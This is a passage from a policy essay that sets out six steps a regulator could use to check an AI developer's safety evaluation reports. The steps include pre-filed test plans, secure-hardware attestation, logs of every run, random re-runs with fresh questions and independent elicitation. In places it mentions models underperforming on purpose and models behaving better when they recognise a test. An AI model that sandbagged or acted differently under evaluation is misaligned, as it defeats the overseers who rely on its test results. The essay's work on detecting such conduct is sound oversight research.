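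A partial separation would avoid the worst of this. The regulator could promise not to fine a developer for bad results it reports promptly, while keeping the power to delay the model and to fine the developer for hiding or falsifying results. But developers usually want to avoid delay most of all, so the promise would remove only a small part of their motive to understate the danger.

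## Assembling a check on a developer's safety evaluations

A penalty deters false reporting only if someone has a fair chance of finding the false figure. Suppose a regulator will receive a report with 40 evaluation results for a new model, including the 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology. The regulator can demand the developer's records and test the model itself, as the European Commission can, but it has too few staff to repeat all 40 tests. It can still check the report in six steps, starting before the developer runs any tests.

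### 1. Fix in advance what the developer will report

The developer first files a plan that lists every test it will run. For each test, the plan gives the version of the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the scoring method and any threshold. If the plan lists 42 tests and the report contains 40, the regulator can ask about the other two. A developer may have good reason to change a test partway through, for example after finding an error in the answer key. It should then explain the change and report the results of both versions.

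The regulator should also prescribe the format, because developers otherwise report very different things. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, and 75 percent had some safety information. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, without describing how the developer tested the model or where it failed. Popular models were no better documented than others. The study relied largely on counting safety keywords, so it is a better measure of how much developers wrote about safety than of how well they tested for it. It proposes a standard safety card covering which earlier models a model derives from, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests.

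Redactions can undermine even a good format. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Under the proposal, a developer would write its own framework and report, then decide what to redact, and the annual audit would not check whether the report was complete. Khan wants the law to specify the report's fields, the level of detail and how often developers must file. Khan also wants a regulator to receive a confidential, unredacted copy, and someone to be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

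### 2. Confirm that the tested model is the one in use

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in a model changes its hash. If the tested model and the public one have the same hash, they are the same model. But the regulator usually has to trust the developer, who calculates both hashes.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose letting secure hardware do this. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. An audit would work as follows:

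1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The auditor sends these to the sealed area in encrypted form, and the developer sends its model the same way.
3. The processor runs the test and signs a statement that contains the score and the hashes of the model, program and questions.
4. The signed statement goes into a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users from similar hardware, that hardware compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ.

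The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the model's inner workings.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model. They had to compress the model to fit it into the sealed area, and it scored 51.4 percent on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version on ordinary hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much, mostly because the sealed area had no graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think adding one might reduce the cost to about five times the usual amount, but the secure hardware available in 2025 could not spread a large model over several graphics processors. The prototype therefore shows that the idea works on a small model, but not that a regulator could use it on a leading one.

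*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents secure hardware as an alternative to purely mathematical proofs, which need far more computing power. But everyone then has to trust the hardware's maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the particular implementation. The signature also doesn't show whether the questions were any good.

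The biology test poses another problem because evaluators need a copy of the model without refusals, and that copy has a different hash from the public model. Schnabl and colleagues' hardware can certify that it made one model from another, and they used this ability for the compressed version. They suggest extending it to further training, which might one day make it possible to link a public model to its copy without refusals.

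A cheaper method is to send both models the same prompts and compare the statistical patterns of their answers. Brundage and colleagues include these "signatures" in their proposals for auditors. Comparing signatures could have revealed that the Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard differed from the one Meta released.

### 3. Require every run, including the failed ones

Suppose the model's true score on the biology test is 51 percent, and the developer runs the test ten times with 200 new questions each time. Scores will typically vary by about 3.5 points by chance, so the lowest of the ten will be about 46 percent on average. A sealed log would show whether the developer had reported only the lowest score, provided the developer ran all its tests inside the logging system.

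The regulator can check whether the log includes every run by comparing it with records of the evaluation team's computing time. If the team used three times as much as the logged runs needed, the developer should explain the rest. This works best for tests in which a model acts on its own for hours. A 200-question quiz uses so little computing time that a developer could easily hide an unlogged run.

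People inside the company are better placed to notice missing runs. An internal audit team checks a company's risk controls and reports to the board instead of the managers it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, favor a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. Staff can see secret information with less risk of a leak, while outsiders add expertise and some independence.

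Signatories to the EU's code of practice are already expected to make the board or a similar body responsible for assurance about their risk management. A regulator could also require the chief auditor to sign a statement that the log is complete. Signing would give the auditor a personal reason to look for missing runs, but the company pays the auditor, so the regulator should still do its own checks.

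### 4. Re-run a random sample with fresh questions

The regulator draws the sample by lot after the developer has filed its report, so the developer can't prepare only the results that someone will check. Suppose the developer has distorted 4 of the 40 results and the regulator re-runs 5. It misses all four only if every draw picks an honest result, which has a probability of

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57.

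The regulator will therefore include at least one distorted result 43 percent of the time. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Results re-run | If 1 of 40 is distorted | If 2 are | If 4 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 24% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% |

A random sample is good at catching a developer that distorts results often, but it can easily miss a single false figure. In the earlier example of a $200 million gain, the maximum EU fine outweighed the gain only if the chance of exposure was above one in three. The regulator would have to re-run 14 of the 40 results to have that chance of catching a single false one, even if every re-run revealed the truth.

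Re-runs don't always reveal the truth, because scores vary by chance. A score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about one percentage point. The usual 95 percent margin is twice that, so the true rate could easily be 88 or 92.

Suppose a developer tests its safeguards on 1,000 questions and reports that the model refused 93 percent, when the true rate is 90 percent. A regulator then runs the test with 1,000 fresh questions. Because chance affects both scores, the regulator should take a gap between them seriously only if it exceeds about 2.4 points, and it has about a 7 in 10 chance of finding a gap that large. With 200 fresh questions, the gap has to exceed about 4.5 points, and the chance of finding one falls to 1 in 4.

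If the developer exaggerated all four distorted results by three points, ten re-runs of 1,000 questions each would have a 56 percent chance of exposing at least one of them, compared with 70 percent in the table. With 200 questions each, the chance would fall to 23 percent. A regulator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a few large re-runs than from many small ones.

Honest developers will also trigger some false alarms. About one honest result in 40 would fall short by more than the margin through bad luck, so ten re-runs of honest results have about a 1 in 5 chance of producing at least one suspicious gap. The regulator should repeat the test with another set of questions before it accuses anyone.

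**Which results to pick.** Evaluators often choose which results to re-run instead of drawing them at random. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The 46 percent result would qualify. A regulator could re-run the six results closest to a threshold and draw another four at random from the remaining 34. It would check every result near a threshold, but if all four distorted results were among the 34, its chance of re-running at least one would be 41 percent, compared with 70 percent if it drew all ten at random.

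The regulator should choose the targeted results itself. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the outsiders' tests go. A developer that wanted to hide a problem with its 46 percent result would offer them a different result to check. The forum argues that outside tests can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. That is a good reason to let the developer run the 40 tests, but not to let it choose which ones outsiders repeat.

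If the new questions are harder than the old ones, a developer will look dishonest even if it isn't. To allow for this, the regulator can give both sets to several models from other companies. If those models all score about three points lower on the new set, the regulator should expect the same drop from the developer's model. If only the developer's model does much worse, the developer may have trained it on the old questions.

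**Counting the worst wording.** A developer can also raise a safety score by choosing wordings its model handles well. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, prove a result about a similar problem on online platforms. An auditor scores each post for harm and limits the average score of the posts a platform recommends. The platform can lower its average by replacing a harmful post with a reworded version that does the same damage to readers but that the scoring software rates as less harmful.

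Burnat and Davidson's solution is to publish groups of equivalent versions in advance and give every version the highest score in its group. Swapping versions then gains the platform nothing. They prove that

H ≤ M ÷ α + η.

H is the true share of harmful recommendations, and M is the average score under the new rule. Each harmful group has a highest score, and α is the lowest of these. The last term, η, allows for errors in the groups and labels.

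In an invented example, harmful posts score at least 0.85 in their original wording and at most 0.15 when reworded, and the limit on the average score is 0.20. With ordinary scoring, a platform could recommend only harmful posts, reworded, and still pass. The new rule would limit harmful posts to at most 23.5 percent of its recommendations (0.20 ÷ 0.85).

An AI regulator could adapt the rule by writing each dangerous request in ten ways and counting the model as safe on that request only if it refuses all ten. A model that refuses 97 percent of individual wordings, and whose failures are random, would pass on 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, of the requests. The regulator would therefore need a lower pass mark than for a test that words each request only one way.

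The proof has limits that matter for AI. It doesn't cover wordings outside the published groups, which are the ones a user trying to get around safeguards would look for. It also assumes that the platform had no influence over the rules. Burnat and Davidson tested the rule only on invented data. Their allowance for labelling errors has to hold for the worst case, because a platform could concentrate on the few posts that the auditor had labelled wrongly.

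### 5. Test elicitation independently

If the developer got 46 percent with a weak setup, a regulator that copies the setup will get about 46 percent too. A separate team should therefore ignore the developer's method and try to get the highest score it can, given several weeks and the same tools the developer had. It should also look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors do this with access to the model's internals.

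The plan should specify in advance that the developer's duties depend on the highest valid score anyone obtains. Independent elicitation can overturn a reassuring result more easily than it can confirm one. If the outside team gets 51 and has ruled out leaked answers and faulty questions, the model has crossed the threshold. If the team gets 43, its setup was probably weaker than the developer's, so its score only weakly supports the developer's 46.

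A developer may object that a determined team with special access can bring out abilities that no ordinary user could reach. The objection is fair for a model that the company keeps on its own servers with good safeguards. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download and retrain, or one that a thief might steal. The plan should state which kind of misuse the test represents and how much time and money the person misusing the model would have.

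### 6. Compare the results with incidents after release

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American think tank AEI. To check a developer's safety results against these reports, the regulator should ask the developer to state before release what the results imply about misuse.

Suppose people misused the old model in 20 known serious cases over six months, and the developer says the new safeguards let through only a fifth as much misuse. If the number of users and the reporting stay the same, there should be about 4 cases in the next six months. Fifteen cases would be very strong evidence that something was wrong. But if the old model had been involved in only 10 cases, the prediction would be 2, and chance alone would produce 4 or more about one time in seven. Incident counts can therefore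 reveal large failures of safeguards but not small ones, and they come too late to prevent the first disaster.

Incident reports are central to the Carnegie recommendations on implementing SB 53. Ziosi and coauthors see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, because acting too early could lock in poor rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. They want California to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents and to decide how to sort the reports by urgency. They also call for preparations in case AI starts doing AI research by itself. Much of that research would happen inside companies, where outsiders would see few incidents.

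### How much the developer can still hide

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels are a useful measure of how much a check leaves to trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an online connection, with safety filters on or off; selected documents | Most of what the company tells it |
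| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | That its samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; power to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
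| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor at the second level repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the tested model is the one in use, and can catch a company that reports only favorable results. The six steps are mostly at this level, so they should work well against carelessness and selective reporting. They could still miss a secret training run or a group of employees who agreed to deceive the regulator.

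This limit is a problem because Brundage and colleagues also say that higher levels suit cases where a company has strong incentives to cut corners. A developer that would lose $200 million by scoring above 50 has such an incentive. Even an audit costing several million dollars a year would be cheap by comparison, so the main obstacle is technical. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Until then, a regulator can use individual elements of the higher levels, such as sealed logs and secure hardware, for the few highest-stakes results.

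Many of the paper's writers work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain business from its proposals. Their warning that the levels available today can't rule out deception is more credible because it goes against that interest.

### Five objections

**Developers have secrets worth protecting.** The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test exactly may require techniques that a company can't safely share. Secure hardware would eventually help, because neither side would have to show the other its material. In the meantime, evaluators can work in a closed room on the company's premises, with access that expires when the job ends. Evaluators still won't be able to see some secrets, and the regulator should mark results that depend on them as unverified.

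**There are too few evaluators.** California tried to address this with two laws signed in September 2026. They create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry is due by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may do the audits it covers. A software trade group objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

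The registry should make auditors easier to vet, but it won't create more of them. The laws also define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a registered auditor might never re-run an evaluation. CalMatters reported in October that a group of experts was due to advise the governor in November on what should count as an adequate audit.

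The workload is smaller than it may seem. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that the government could assess them itself, faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If each of the five kept that pace, there would be about 17 releases a year and, at ten re-runs per release, about 170 re-runs. At $1 million per release, a second-level check would cost about $17 million a year. Hiring enough biologists and security specialists would probably be harder than finding the money.

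**Test questions leak.** When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them and train the next model on them. The regulator should therefore retire questions after one use or keep them inside secure hardware. Writing 1,000 good new questions for each of ten tests is a lot of work, and the Frontier Model Forum is right that repeating tests takes significant resources. The regulator can save effort by generating variants of old questions, but a model trained on the originals may also do better on the variants.

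**Developers may capture the regulator.** Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, the federal testing body would develop its methods with the companies it tests. A body that can revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. The field is also small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' summaries. None of these moves suggests wrongdoing, but a regulator's staff will often deal with former colleagues and possible future employers.

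Public rules would make favoritism easier to spot. The regulator could draw its sample with a public lottery, publish every gap it found and explain in writing any result it excused. Brundage and colleagues also propose a separate body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. A government could have that body repeat a few of the regulator's re-runs, as the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's auditors.

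**Models change too fast.** If a new model comes out every 110 days, an annual audit would miss about two of every three releases, and a check that takes months may end after the next model has come out. Gomez and colleagues find that assurance about a particular model goes out of date much faster than assurance about the company's management and controls. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline, so a slow or understaffed regulator would in effect approve any model it hadn't finished checking.

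A regulator can do much of the work early by approving the plan and writing the questions while the developer is still training the model. Before release, it can re-run only the tests whose results could trigger a duty and leave the random sample until after release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example when the developer changes the model. Checks after release are less useful for a model that people can download, because nobody can take it back.

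### Which check catches which distortion

Most of the strong evidence comes from outside AI, and no regulator has tried all six steps together.

| Distortion | Check that can catch it | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing tests or results | Random re-runs with fresh questions | Strong in Gujarat, where backchecks were part of a package that cut false passes by four fifths; less tested in AI |
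| Reporting a safeguard that isn't ready, or testing a different version | Comparing the tested model with the one in use | Moderate: re-tests exposed differences for Llama 4 and o3; secure hardware has worked only on a small model |
| Counting one test several times | A plan filed in advance, and a comparison of the questions | Weak: it should work, but nobody has measured how well |
| Reporting the best of several runs | A sealed log of every run | Moderate: automatic air monitors in China ended one kind of selective reporting, but some cities then tampered with the air samples |
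| Leaving out a bad result | A plan filed in advance, and a log | Weak: no trial with AI developers |
| Choosing easy or familiar questions | Fresh questions, with the worst wording counting | Moderate: disguised wording greatly changed Chinese models' scores; the formal proof covers only published wordings |
| Hiding capacity through weak elicitation | An independent team that tries to get the highest score | Moderate that setup changes scores; weak that outsiders can match a developer's best setup |
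| A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test | Samples of real use, and incidents after release | Strong for cars, where road tests exposed Volkswagen; weak for AI |
| Deception that many employees help to hide | Whistleblowers, and audits at the two highest levels | Weak: insiders exposed some Soviet managers, but nobody has yet carried out such an audit of an AI developer |
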